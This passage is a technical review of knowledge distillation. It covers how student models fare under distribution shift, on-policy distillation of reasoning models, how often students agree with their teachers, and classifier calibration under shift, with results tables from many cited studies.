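Half of the rise on HANS in the table comes between 8,000 and 10,000 examples, which is too abrupt to attribute confidently to the extra 2,000 examples. HANS scores can vary greatly between runs, and the paper doesn't report that variation for these figures. It also has no such table for ordinary distillation, so it is unclear whether 50,000 original examples would do as well as a smaller set with paraphrases.

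The content of the training examples also matters. Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model, on WANLI, an inference dataset that crowd workers and a language model wrote together. The model scored only 78.3% on WANLI, but its accuracy held up on all three parts of HANS.

### Does the gap between teacher and student widen under shift?

Kannangara and Dutta write that the gap between teacher and student is much larger out of distribution than in distribution. They report no teacher scores in the main text or the appendix, so their results cannot support this claim. Even teacher scores would not show that distillation caused the gap, because the teachers trained on each task's full training set and the students trained on subsets.

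The paper also describes its models inconsistently. The main text describes a DeBERTa student with about 71 million parameters and "base" teachers, while the appendix describes a student with 22 million parameters and "small" teachers. The model card for Microsoft's *DeBERTaV3* explains the two student sizes, since the smallest version has 22 million parameters in its main layers and another 48 million in the table that turns tokens into numbers. But the "base" and "small" teachers are different models, with 86 million and 44 million parameters in their main layers.

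Whether the teacher was DeBERTa "small" or "base" makes a difference. When Microsoft fine-tuned the models, the student's version scored 88.1% on MNLI, compared with 88.3% for "small" and 90.6% for "base". On SQuAD 2.0, the student's version beat "small" by 84.8 to 82.8. If the appendix is right that the teacher was "small", the student was about as capable as its teacher, and any large gap between them must come from something other than capacity.

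After ordinary distillation, the student scores 82.0% on MNLI and 70.6 on SQuAD 2.0, which is 6 and 14 points below Microsoft's scores for the same model. The most likely reason is that the student was trained on less data, though the training settings may differ too.

*Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (Stacey and Rei, 2023) reports how the teachers performed under distribution shift. Stacey and Rei also fine-tuned each student on human labels alone. The table shows how many points each student scored below its teacher.

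| Teacher → student (training data → shifted data) | Ordinary data, labels only | Ordinary data, distilled | Shifted data, labels only | Shifted data, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large → DistilRoBERTa (MNLI → HANS) | 5.8 | 5.5 | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| DeBERTa → BERT (SNLI → MNLI) | 1.9 | 1.5 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| BERT → TinyBERT (SNLI → MNLI) | 12.3 | 10.3 | 20.7 | 19.2 |

Under distribution shift, the distilled students fall another 7 to 9 points behind their teachers. Students trained without a teacher also fall further behind under shift, and their gap is larger in every case, so distillation did not cause the gap and even narrowed it a little. Size probably explains most of the gap for TinyBERT, which has 4.4 million parameters to its teacher's 110 million. DeBERTa and BERT are closer in size, at 184 million and 110 million, so DeBERTa's newer design and pretraining may matter more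 for that pair.

### Generating the inputs that the training data lack

Stacey and Rei tried to close the gap by training the student on generated text resembling the domains where it would be tested. They asked GPT-3 for sentences that might appear in, for example, a magazine article or a travel guide, without showing it any examples from the test domains. GPT-3 then wrote a second sentence for each one. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the resulting set of about 48,000 unlabelled pairs.

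With DeBERTa as the teacher, the BERT student's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 77.4% on the MNLI genres that GPT-3 had mostly imitated. It rose by a similar amount, from 75.2% to 77.1%, on genres that GPT-3 had not been prompted to imitate. Both improvements are small compared with the 9-point gap.

The teacher's probabilities were essential. The second sentences that GPT-3 generated often didn't fit their intended labels. When Stacey and Rei trained TinyBERT on those labels instead of the teacher's probabilities, its accuracy on MNLI fell from 54.2% to 45.6%.

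Students can become more robust without new training text. Repeating the training examples that small models got wrong and averaging the outputs of several teachers raised DistilRoBERTa from 61.8% to 65.9% on HANS. Adding 4,695 generated pairs aimed at word overlap gave a similar result, 65.1%.

The same approach can work much better on images. In *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025) left whole groups out of the training data. One student learned to tell women from men using only photos of young blond women and older men who were not blond. On test photos that included every combination of gender, age and hair color, 96% of its disagreements with its CLIP teacher were on photos from groups missing from its training data.

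Popp and colleagues then used an image generator to alter the training photos until the teacher was confident of the right answer and the student was not. This tends to produce combinations missing from the training photos, such as young blond men, without anyone naming the shortcut. The student's accuracy on the worst group rose from 53.4% to 88.2%, close to the teacher's 91.9%. On bird photos, where the background was the shortcut, it rose from 13.0% to only 39.5%, far below the teacher's 93.8%.

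Simpler methods achieved much of the gain on birds. Stronger cropping and flipping, combined with blending pairs of training photos, raised accuracy on the worst group to 37.2% without any generated images. Adding the generated images raised it to 51.6%. But Zhang and colleagues found that the benefit of augmentation fell sharply under distribution shift, so a developer cannot count on generic augmentation to help.

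All of these methods need a teacher that is right about the inputs missing from the student's data. Popp and colleagues replaced the CLIP teacher with a weaker one that scored 75.7% on its worst group of faces. With ordinary distillation, the student then scored 38.4% on its own worst group, 15 points lower than with the stronger teacher.

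## Reasoning models: when a student generalizes beyond the data it was distilled on

Many of the students described so far lost more accuracy than their teachers when the inputs changed. The strongest evidence that distillation need not have this effect comes from reasoning models, language models trained to write out a chain of steps before they answer. Some of these students, distilled only on short maths problems in English, also improved at Chinese maths, programming and science.

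### How on-policy distillation works

The simplest way to distil a reasoning model is to train it on a fixed set of teacher answers. The teacher solves each training problem once, the developer usually discards solutions with a wrong final answer, and the student learns to predict each next token of the remaining solutions. The student therefore practises continuing only the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it must continue from text unlike any in its training data. Even a familiar question can therefore lead the student out of distribution, and errors build up over a long solution.

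On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers instead. (A policy, in this field, is a model's way of choosing its next output.) Each training step goes as follows:

1. The student receives a batch of problems and writes a solution to each.
2. The teacher processes these solutions. At every position, it computes its own probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far.
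3. The loss compares the two models' probabilities at each position, and training moves the student's towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new solutions for the next batch.

The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over problems x, the student's solutions y and the T tokens of each solution:

L = E_{x, y ~ p_S} [ (1/T) · Σ_t KL(p_S(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_T(· | x, y_<t)) ]

Here y_<t is the part of the solution before token t. The standard distillation loss in the introduction uses the forward version, KL(p_T ‖ p_S), which gives most weight to tokens that the teacher considers likely. Reverse KL gives most weight to tokens that the student considers likely. Two imaginary students show the difference at a point where "so" and "therefore" would both be good next words:

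| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| "therefore" | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| "unless" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Forward KL | | 1.571 | 0.352 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.621 | 0.892 |

Forward KL favours student B, which covers everything the teacher might write but also often writes "unless", while reverse KL favours student A, which uses only one of the teacher's two good words but almost never writes a bad one.

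Comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so many developers compare them only for the token the student wrote. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.2, the difference ln 0.2 − ln 0.6 is −1.10, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gave it 0.9, the difference is +0.41, and training makes it more likely.

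### Does it matter who writes the answers?

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, compared training on fixed teacher answers with an on-policy method, using a student with 3 billion parameters and a teacher with 7 billion. On MATH500, which resembles the training problems, the student scored 58.0% with fixed answers and 62.8% with the on-policy method. On Omni-Math, which is harder and comes from a different source, it scored 26.5% and 32.0%. Training on fixed answers was slightly worse than no training. The original student scored 60.2% on MATH500 and 28.5% on Omni-Math when its prompt included the instructions used to get good reasoning from the teacher. Giving more weight to tokens to which the student assigned high probability raised the fixed-answer score on MATH500 to 62.6%, without any student-written answers.

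The on-policy method in this comparison also used a different loss, which could explain part of its advantage. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the source of the training answers, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate separately. The students had 1 billion parameters and the teachers 8 billion. Over three reasoning tasks, the best average accuracy was 72% when students trained on their own answers and 73% when they trained on the teachers'. How much the students forgot about other tasks depended mostly on the learning rate. Their average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher rate.

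On-policy training, in which the student trains on its own answers, made little difference in distribution but helped when the test problems were harder than the training problems. In one task, Countdown, the student trained on puzzles that involve combining three given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles with four numbers, students trained on-policy were 10 to 15% more accurate, although this advantage did not reliably last through further training.

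### From English maths to Chinese, code and science

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, tested much larger shifts. Their main students were the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, trained by on-policy distillation on English maths problems. They tested these students on maths in Chinese, long chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next, programming, and graduate-level science questions.

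The results depended heavily on whether the teacher and student derived from the same base model (a same-origin pair) or different ones (a cross-origin pair). For example, other developers made the same-origin teachers JustRL and Nemotron by further training the 1.5-billion-parameter student with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. JustRL was trained on maths, and Nemotron on several subjects.

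When the teachers had the same origin as the students, training on English maths brought both students close to their teachers on Chinese maths, linked problems and programming. When the smaller student was distilled from Nemotron, training on maths problems raised its science score about as much as training on science problems did.

Transfer also worked in the opposite direction. In the table, some students learned only from science questions and instruction-following tasks, after Li and colleagues had removed the maths questions from the science data:

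| Accuracy (%) | Chinese maths | Two linked problems | Average of five maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.2 | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Nemotron (teacher) | 16.6 | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| Student of Nemotron, maths only | 17.0 | 13.6 | 15.8 |
| Student of Nemotron, science and instructions only | 15.7 | 13.8 | 14.9 |
| JustRL (teacher) | 19.3 on average; 23.0 here | 16.3 | 19.3 |
| Student of JustRL, science and instructions only | 21.1 | 12.3 | 17.5 |

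Learning from Nemotron without any maths problems closed 77% of the gap in average maths score, compared with 89% for learning from it with maths problems. Learning from JustRL without maths problems closed 83% of the gap. (The table omits the student that learned maths from JustRL, because its published scores are identical to JustRL's own on all five tests, which is probably a copying error.)

The students seem to have learned a way of reasoning more than a set of answers. Problems that the teacher failed on all four attempts were as useful for training as problems that it always solved. Even grade-school problems gave more than 80% of the usual gain. A same-origin teacher differs relatively little from its student, and a plausible explanation is that these differences appear in almost any solution. Li and colleagues found support for this when they compared the 16 next tokens that each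 model ranked as most likely. Same-origin pairs shared more of these tokens from the start, and the overlap grew during training. In cross-origin pairs, it stayed flat or shrank.

A teacher's weaknesses transfer in the same way. JustRL was worse at science than the student it taught, and distillation lowered the student's science score whether the student trained on maths or science problems. A developer who tested only maths would have seen a clear improvement and missed the decline in science.

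A stronger cross-origin teacher often produced a worse student than a weaker same-origin one. Light-R1-14B was clearly more accurate than Polaris-7B, a same-origin teacher, but its 7-billion-parameter student was much weaker and gained almost nothing on linked problems. Students of cross-origin teachers also improved much more at programming when they trained on programming problems than when they trained on maths. Cross-origin transfer was sometimes broader. After training on English maths problems with Qwen3-32B as its teacher, an 8-billion-parameter student clearly improved on Chinese and linked maths problems, but its programming score hardly changed.

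Applying these results to small models requires care. In the main comparisons, the same-origin teachers were the same size as their students, so distillation changed what the students could do without saving computation. A company that wants a smaller model normally needs a larger teacher with a different base model, so the relevant results are the less encouraging cross-origin ones. The cross-origin teachers in those comparisons were also larger than their students, so the size difference may explain part of the poorer transfer.

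### Distillation during pretraining

Distillation can favour generalization even when the teacher and student start from separate random weights. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on a fixed set of 50 billion tokens from educational web pages, using the standard distillation loss. They tried 24 teachers that varied in size and amount of training, and measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 12 tokens, so lower is better.

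The best teachers lowered the student's perplexity by 4.3% on new text from its training collection, and by 8.9% on average across 11 other collections, including news, legal documents and computer code. By comparison, training the same model without a teacher on 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion lowered its average perplexity on the other collections by about 7%.

The teacher did not have to be better than the student to help. A teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student, but a different random seed, improved the student's perplexity by 1.0% on the training collection and 3.5% on other data. A teacher less than half the student's size made the student 0.3% worse on the training collection but 1.6% better on other data. Soft labels may help because several next tokens are often reasonable.

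These gains are slightly optimistic because Lu and Liu chose the best of six weights for the teacher's term separately for each measure. The student was also learning from broad web text, so its good results elsewhere are weak evidence about students trained on a single task. As in the reasoning experiments, a stronger teacher was not always better. Distilling from the largest teacher improved perplexity on the other collections by 8.9% when that teacher had trained on 100 billion tokens, but by only 7.2% when it had trained on 300 billion.

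### Where the generalization stops

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, found that on-policy distillation can also make a student worse outside its training data. They used reinforcement learning to turn copies of Qwen3-8B into three maths specialists, each with its own training set, and distilled each specialist back into the original model. On easier maths tests, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On contest problems, the students scored 8.6 points below the original model and the teachers scored 11.4 points below it, so distillation passed on most of the teachers' losses.

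This result partly follows from how the researchers sorted the tests. They counted a test as in distribution only if all three specialist teachers kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it. At least one teacher was therefore already worse than the original model on every out-of-distribution test, and one would expect its student to be worse too.

Their experiment with Qwen3-32B as the teacher avoids this problem, because that model was not used to sort the tests and was generally better than the student. The students reached 99% of its score on the easier tests but still scored 3.0 points below their own starting level on the contests. The narrow training data seem to be the cause here, because when Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the grade-school problems with problems from a broader collection, the student beat the original model on all five tests.

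Li and colleagues' students gained from grade-school problems, whereas these students lost accuracy on contest problems, perhaps because Li and colleagues' started far below their teachers in maths. Qwen3-8B already solved about 66% of the problems from AIME 2025, a difficult contest, so it had more accuracy to lose, as CLIP did with drawings.

As with CLIP, some methods can preserve what the model could already do. Wang and colleagues added coding problems to one student's training and used the original model as the teacher for those problems. This raised the student's score on AIME 2025 from 60.8% to 67.5%, above the original model's, and lowered its grade-school score by only 0.2 points. It also improved five of the eight out-of-distribution scores they measured.

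A student that learned two skills separately could not always combine them. One student learned coding from one teacher and how to work with long documents from another, and improved at both. On coding questions about long documents, it scored 44%, the same as before distillation, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%.

Transfer was also weak for a student trained on questions about charts from ChartQA and tested on CharXiv and ChartQAPro, which contain different and harder charts. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes both images and text, into a 2-billion-parameter student. The student trained on its own answers to 100 ChartQA questions.

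| Accuracy (%) | ChartQA | CharXiv | ChartQAPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 66.8 | 25.8 | 27.6 |
| Student after 100 questions | 81.1 | 28.8 | 30.6 |
| Teacher | 84.4 | 41.2 | 40.6 |

Distillation closed 81% of the gap to the teacher on ChartQA, but only 19% on CharXiv and 23% on ChartQAPro. Using 3,000 questions instead of 100 barely changed the CharXiv score, which was 28.7% with the larger set. Training on the teacher's correct answers to 3,000 questions gave 28.9%, so training on answers the student wrote was no better here. The teacher and student come from the same family but have separate base models, so they would count as a cross-origin pair. Their limited transfer fits what Li and colleagues found for such pairs.

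In the same models, on-policy distillation reversed an earlier improvement in how often the student finished its solutions. On geometry problems, the teacher finished 78% of its solutions within the length limit, and a student trained on the teacher's correct solutions finished 76%. When Yang and colleagues continued that student's training with on-policy distillation, its share fell to 62%, about the same as before either round of training. The teacher's correct solutions had all reached an answer, but on-policy training also included the student's unfinished solutions, where the teacher gave almost no probability to stopping.

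### What this means for a narrow service

A student trained on one subject may also learn things outside that subject from its teacher. This can make a service more robust, because the student may already know how to respond when customers ask for something slightly different from the training examples or write in another language.

The same transfer makes it harder to know what the student can do and where it has become worse. Some developers use a different teacher for each subject, hoping that each teacher will affect only the subject it is used for. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter student learned maths from Light-R1-14B, and science and instruction-following from Polaris-7B. As the share of maths problems rose from about a quarter to three quarters, the student's scores fell on all four maths tests. Polaris-7B was very good at maths and had the same origin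 as the student, so it improved the student's maths even though it was used only for the other subjects. Li and colleagues warn against treating this division of subjects as a safety boundary.

The training method also affects which of the teacher's behaviors the student learns. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained with reverse KL on their own answers mostly kept writing in English, while students trained with the other combinations of answers and loss almost always wrote in Spanish. The teacher probably still assigned high probability to English continuations when given the student's English text, so reverse KL did little to push the student toward Spanish.

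All of this applies to students that write text. A classifier with a fixed list of labels can't write code even if its teacher can, though it may still learn its teacher's shortcuts. The developer of a student that writes text should compare it with the model it started from, both on subjects the service covers and on subjects it doesn't. The developer should also check the student's confidence separately, since better answers do not guarantee better calibration.

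## How often students disagree with their teachers

A developer who has tested a teacher thoroughly will want to rely on the results for its student too. That works only if the two models usually give the same answers. Fidelity is how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's, whether or not these are correct. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measure it in two ways over n test inputs:

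agreement = (1/n) · Σ_i 1[ŷ_T(x_i) = ŷ_S(x_i)]

divergence = (1/n) · Σ_i KL(p_T(x_i) ‖ p_S(x_i))

Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which teacher and student choose the same answer. KL divergence measures how much their probabilities differ, and is zero when the probabilities are identical. If the teacher gives one of two classes a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.55, they choose the same answer, but the KL divergence is 0.41.

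### What accuracy says about agreement

Neither measure uses the correct answers, and accuracy sets only loose limits on agreement. Suppose a teacher is right on 90% of inputs and its student on 88%. If they never make a mistake on the same input, they differ on 10% + 12% = 22% of inputs and agree on 78%. If the student repeats all the teacher's wrong answers and adds 2% of its own, they agree on 98%. In general, with accuracies a_T and a_S,

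a_T + a_S − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a_T − a_S|

Two accurate models often agree even if neither learned from the other. In a two-class task, the models in the example would agree on 80.4% of inputs if their mistakes were unrelated. Stanton and colleagues therefore also trained control students on a different teacher. If a control agrees with the original teacher about as often as that teacher's own student does, the student's agreement mostly reflects skill at the task.

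### Students that could match their teachers but don't

Most student models in Stanton and colleagues' study had the same architecture as their teacher, or as one member of a group of teachers, and learned only from the teachers' outputs. A student with the same architecture as a single teacher could match it perfectly by having the same weights.

One teacher had trained on only 200 handwritten digits and was about 85% accurate. A student trained on its outputs for a very large set of handwritten characters agreed with it on over 99% of test digits, so the student must have copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

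On CIFAR-100, a 56-layer student agreed with its teacher on less than 80% of test images, even with the largest distillation set. Adding generated images to that set raised agreement but lowered test accuracy. The student had started out more accurate than its teacher, and it lost that advantage as it copied the teacher more closely. When the teacher was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks and is usually more accurate than any one of them, agreement and accuracy rose together.

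The results were similar on ImageNet and on film reviews from IMDb:

| Task and teacher | Teacher accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one network | 74.8 | 75.3 | 85.5 |
| ImageNet, five networks | 76.7 | 75.6 | 88.4 |
| IMDb, one network | 79.4 | 80.4 | 86.5 |
| IMDb, five networks | 82.2 | 81.2 | 90.8 |

Each student is within about a point of its teacher's accuracy but disagrees with it on 9 to 15% of inputs. The film reviews have only two labels, so whenever the models disagree, exactly one is right. When the teacher was a single network, the student must have corrected it on about 7.3% of reviews and misclassified about 6.3% that the teacher got right. These new mistakes made up nearly a third of the student's total, and a developer could not have found them by studying the teacher's mistakes.

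### Capacity, data or optimisation?

Stanton and colleagues tested several explanations for the low agreement. Limited capacity cannot be the main one, because students with the same architecture as their teachers also failed to match them. Doubling the depth of a student distilled from an ensemble raised agreement by only 2 to 3 points.

The distillation data might not show the student enough of the teacher's behaviour. With a five-network teacher on CIFAR-100, ordinary cropping and flipping at a temperature of 4 gave 84.5% agreement. The best alternative, blending pairs of images, gave 86%. The control students often agreed with the teacher almost as much. Using images that the teacher had not trained on also raised agreement slightly, but made the student less accurate.

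The student also failed to match the teacher on the data used for distillation. In one experiment with heavily altered images, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on only 60% of the images. A smaller, 20-layer network agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The optimiser, which adjusts the weights, settled on a different solution from the teacher's.

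To test this, Stanton and colleagues started students from mixtures of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, the student ended up far from the teacher. At 37.5%, it agreed with the teacher on nearly 100% of the training images. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference.

This may help explain why reasoning students learned more from same-origin teachers, whose weights were probably close to the students' from the start. A small student with a different architecture lacks this advantage.

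### Agreement between language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, compared distilled students with students fine-tuned without a teacher. The students were Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, tested on six maths and eight common-sense reasoning tasks. Distillation raised the average maths score by up to 10.4 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 0.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

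Agreement depended heavily on the task. On MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the smallest Qwen student gave the same answer as its 14-billion-parameter teacher 74% of the time before distillation and 85% after. On GSM8K, whose problems need more steps, the two agreed only 35% of the time after distillation.

Ramesh and colleagues report only weak correlations between students' performance and their agreement with their teachers on most tasks. The rank correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.09 in maths and from −0.32 to 0.21 in common sense, and only two of the 14 correlations were statistically significant. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that effective students depart from their teachers' answers.

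The negative correlation between agreement and performance doesn't show that good students differ more from their teachers. On MultiArith, where the correlation was −0.63, the 14-billion-parameter teacher scored 96.2% and its 7-billion-parameter students at least 96.5%, so they must have agreed with it on at least 92.7% of problems. The much less accurate 0.5-billion-parameter student agreed with it on 85%. "Performance" therefore probably means the improvement from distillation rather than accuracy, as Ramesh and colleagues' description of a similar calculation suggests. Small students improve most but are less accurate, so they agree with the teacher less often, and this alone could make the correlation negative. Agreement is then a poor guide to how much distillation helped.

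*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a fairer comparison, which takes a student's agreement with its teacher and subtracts the agreement of a student trained on labels alone. For students with the same architecture as their teacher, this extra agreement correlated strongly with the improvement in performance, including on small datasets. Agreement still never reached 100%.

Matching a teacher's reasoning is different from matching its answers. Ramesh and colleagues also measured how much of the teacher's wording appeared in the student's solutions, and this too correlated only weakly with performance. In one example, the student followed the teacher's steps but calculated 28 × 4 as 56, so its solution was wrong despite scoring high on fidelity. In another, it reached the right answer by entirely different steps.

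### Agreement on shifted inputs

Researchers have rarely measured how often students agree with their teachers on shifted inputs. Stanton and colleagues added random noise and photos of house numbers to the distillation data, which lowered both agreement and accuracy, but they tested only on images from the same source as the teacher's training data. Studies of distillation under shift, such as Kannangara and Dutta's, usually report accuracy rather than agreement.

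Accuracy is an even weaker guide to agreement once it has fallen. Given the scores that Du and colleagues report, BERT-base and DistilBERT could agree on anywhere from 66.5% to 98.1% of MNLI examples, and from 11.0% to 91.4% of HANS examples. The true figure for HANS is probably near the top of its range, because both models answer "entailment" most of the time. High agreement under distribution shift can therefore mean that the student relies on the same shortcut as its teacher.

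In Popp and colleagues' tests on face photos, nearly all of the student's disagreements with its CLIP teacher were on groups missing from the student's training photos. If that is typical, agreement on ordinary test data will overstate how often students agree with their teachers on new kinds of input.

Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025) come close to testing this in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*. Their teachers were CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two models of program code, and some of the students take up less than a hundredth of their teachers' storage. On the task of deciding whether a piece of code has a security flaw, the teachers were about 61% accurate and the students were within 3 percentage points of them, but each student disagreed with its teacher on 29 to 36% of inputs. If the students' mistakes had been unrelated to their teachers',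 they would have disagreed on about 48%, so the students had learned some of their teachers' behaviour, but far from all of it. On an easier task, recognising pieces of code that do the same thing, the teachers were over 96% accurate and the students disagreed with them on only 3 to 7% of inputs.

Awal and colleagues also report discrepancies of up to 62%. This figure includes cases where the student chose the same answer as a very confident teacher but was less confident, so it is not a rate of disagreement.

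In a separate experiment, they renamed variables and functions, which does not change what the code does. A program searched for names that would make each model change a correct answer. In one attack on the easier task, CodeBERT changed 17% of its correct answers, one student changed 49%, and another student, which had trained partly on altered code, changed 33%. Across all the attacks, students changed more answers than their teachers in 20 of 24 comparisons. Panichella, in *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, likewise found compressed code models four times less robust than the originals to small changes of this kind.

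The new names in these attacks were chosen separately for each model. The results therefore show that students are usually easier to fool, but not how often a student and its teacher would disagree on the same renamed code. Measuring that would require running both models on the same altered inputs and comparing their answers.

### Dropping the teacher's mistakes

Lower fidelity can be an improvement, because a perfect copy would repeat every mistake the teacher makes. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, examined which mistakes students copy. Their classifiers distinguish sprays of particles produced by top quarks from the more common sprays produced by lighter particles. The researchers distilled each of six teachers into five students.

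In all 30 pairs, distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. It also made the student repeat more of the teacher's false alarms than the same student did when trained without a teacher, but it removed many more false alarms than it added. The main exception to these benefits was a group of top-quark sprays on which the teacher did poorly. On these, students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and distillation pulled students towards the teacher's mistakes.

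Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) are more pessimistic in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. They trained over 4,000 models on images, sound and text, and compared distilled students with control models that had either no teacher or a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. Where distillation clearly made students more like their teachers, agreement usually rose more on the teachers' wrong answers than on their right ones.

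In one image experiment, agreement rose by about 12 points on the teacher's wrong answers. It rose by 6 points overall, so it must have risen by only 2 or 3 points on the right answers. This is consistent with the physics results. Models trained separately probably agree on most of the answers the teacher gets right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise there.

The fake teacher often produced the most accurate students. In the same experiment, its best students were 65.7% accurate, compared with 64.4% for the real teacher's best students and 64.0% for the best students without a teacher. Improved accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a student has learned its teacher's behaviour.

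A student can gain accuracy by disagreeing with its teacher only where the teacher is wrong. Suppose a teacher is 99% accurate on a two-class task and the student agrees with it on 95% of inputs. The student can correct the teacher on at most 1% of inputs, so it makes new mistakes on at least 4%, and its accuracy must be between 94% and 96%. Similarly, when a teacher has passed a demanding safety test, most of the student's disagreements with it are mistakes.

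### Which test results carry over

A developer should therefore give the student any safety or quality test that the teacher passed, because even a student that matches the teacher's overall score may fail on different inputs. Wang (2026) makes the same argument in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* about abilities that the main score does not measure, such as refusing harmful requests or citing the right evidence. A student's confidence can also differ from its teacher's, as it does between the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its student.

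Wang proposes that developers publish a short statement of which of the teacher's abilities matter for the student's intended use, how they tested those abilities and which losses they accept. Wang does not ask that the student match the teacher in everything, since some differences correct the teacher's faults, and accepts that a brief statement may be enough for a low-risk service.

Students tend to copy some of their teacher's mistakes, so the inputs that the teacher got wrong belong in the student's test set. These inputs are more useful for testing than the ones the teacher got right, but they are not enough on their own. Students can also make new mistakes, as they did on film reviews.

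A developer can measure top-1 agreement without knowing the correct answers, by running both models on a sample of real requests. People can then check the cases where the models differ. This is especially useful when the inputs have just changed and nobody has labelled the new ones. Checking only the disagreements will miss any mistake that the student shares with its teacher, so people should also check some cases where the models agree.

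## Classifier confidence under shift, before and after distillation

Running the teacher alongside the student on every request would cancel the savings from distillation. A system can instead accept the student's high-confidence answers and pass the low-confidence ones to a person or a larger model. Under distribution shift, this works only if the student's confidence falls as its mistakes become more common.

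### Why corrections fitted on clean data stop working

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers' confidence under shift on a large scale. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also tested a model that predicted whether people would click on online ads, simulating shift by replacing a growing share of the category codes in the data with random ones.

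The comparison covers uncorrected models, models with temperature scaling fitted on clean data, and ensembles that average the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE) over the shifted test sets.

| ECE under shift (%) | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
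| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| Ad clicks, median | 9.7 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| Ad clicks, upper quartile | 13.5 | 14.9 | 14.1 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the median expected calibration error (ECE) by about 60% but the upper quartile by only 38%. On the ad data, it made calibration worse.

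A small example shows why the correction weakens. Suppose a two-class model is right on 90% of the clean inputs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.95. A temperature of 1.34 lowers this confidence to 0.90, matching the accuracy. After a shift, the model produces the same raw scores for some new inputs but is right on only 70% of them. Lowering the confidence to 0.70 would take a temperature of 3.48, but the raw scores don't indicate that the temperature should change, and the fitted one still gives a confidence of 0.90.

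Ensembles did much better on images, though not on ad clicks. Their total size doesn't seem to be the reason, because single networks with twice as many filters per layer were no better calibrated under medium and strong shifts. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Even so, running five networks takes five times as much compute as running one, a large increase for a developer who turned to distillation to save money. The developer could distil the ensemble into one student, but these experiments don't show whether the student would keep the ensemble's calibration.

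Even with the best method, high-confidence answers can often be wrong. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

### Pretraining and label smoothing in language models

Desai and Durrett compared BERT and RoBERTa with two small models, DA and ESIM, that used pretrained word vectors but had no other pretraining. They trained each model on SNLI and tested it on MNLI. They also trained the models to recognise Quora questions with the same meaning and tested them on paraphrases from Twitter.

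| Model | Parameters | MNLI accuracy (%) | MNLI ECE (%) | Twitter accuracy (%) | Twitter ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 382,000 | 57.1 | 8.79 | 83.4 | 9.79 |
| ESIM | 4 million | 60.9 | 12.78 | 84.0 | 8.38 |
| BERT | 110 million | 73.5 | 7.03 | 87.6 | 8.51 |
| RoBERTa | 110 million | 78.8 | 3.62 | 86.7 | 9.55 |

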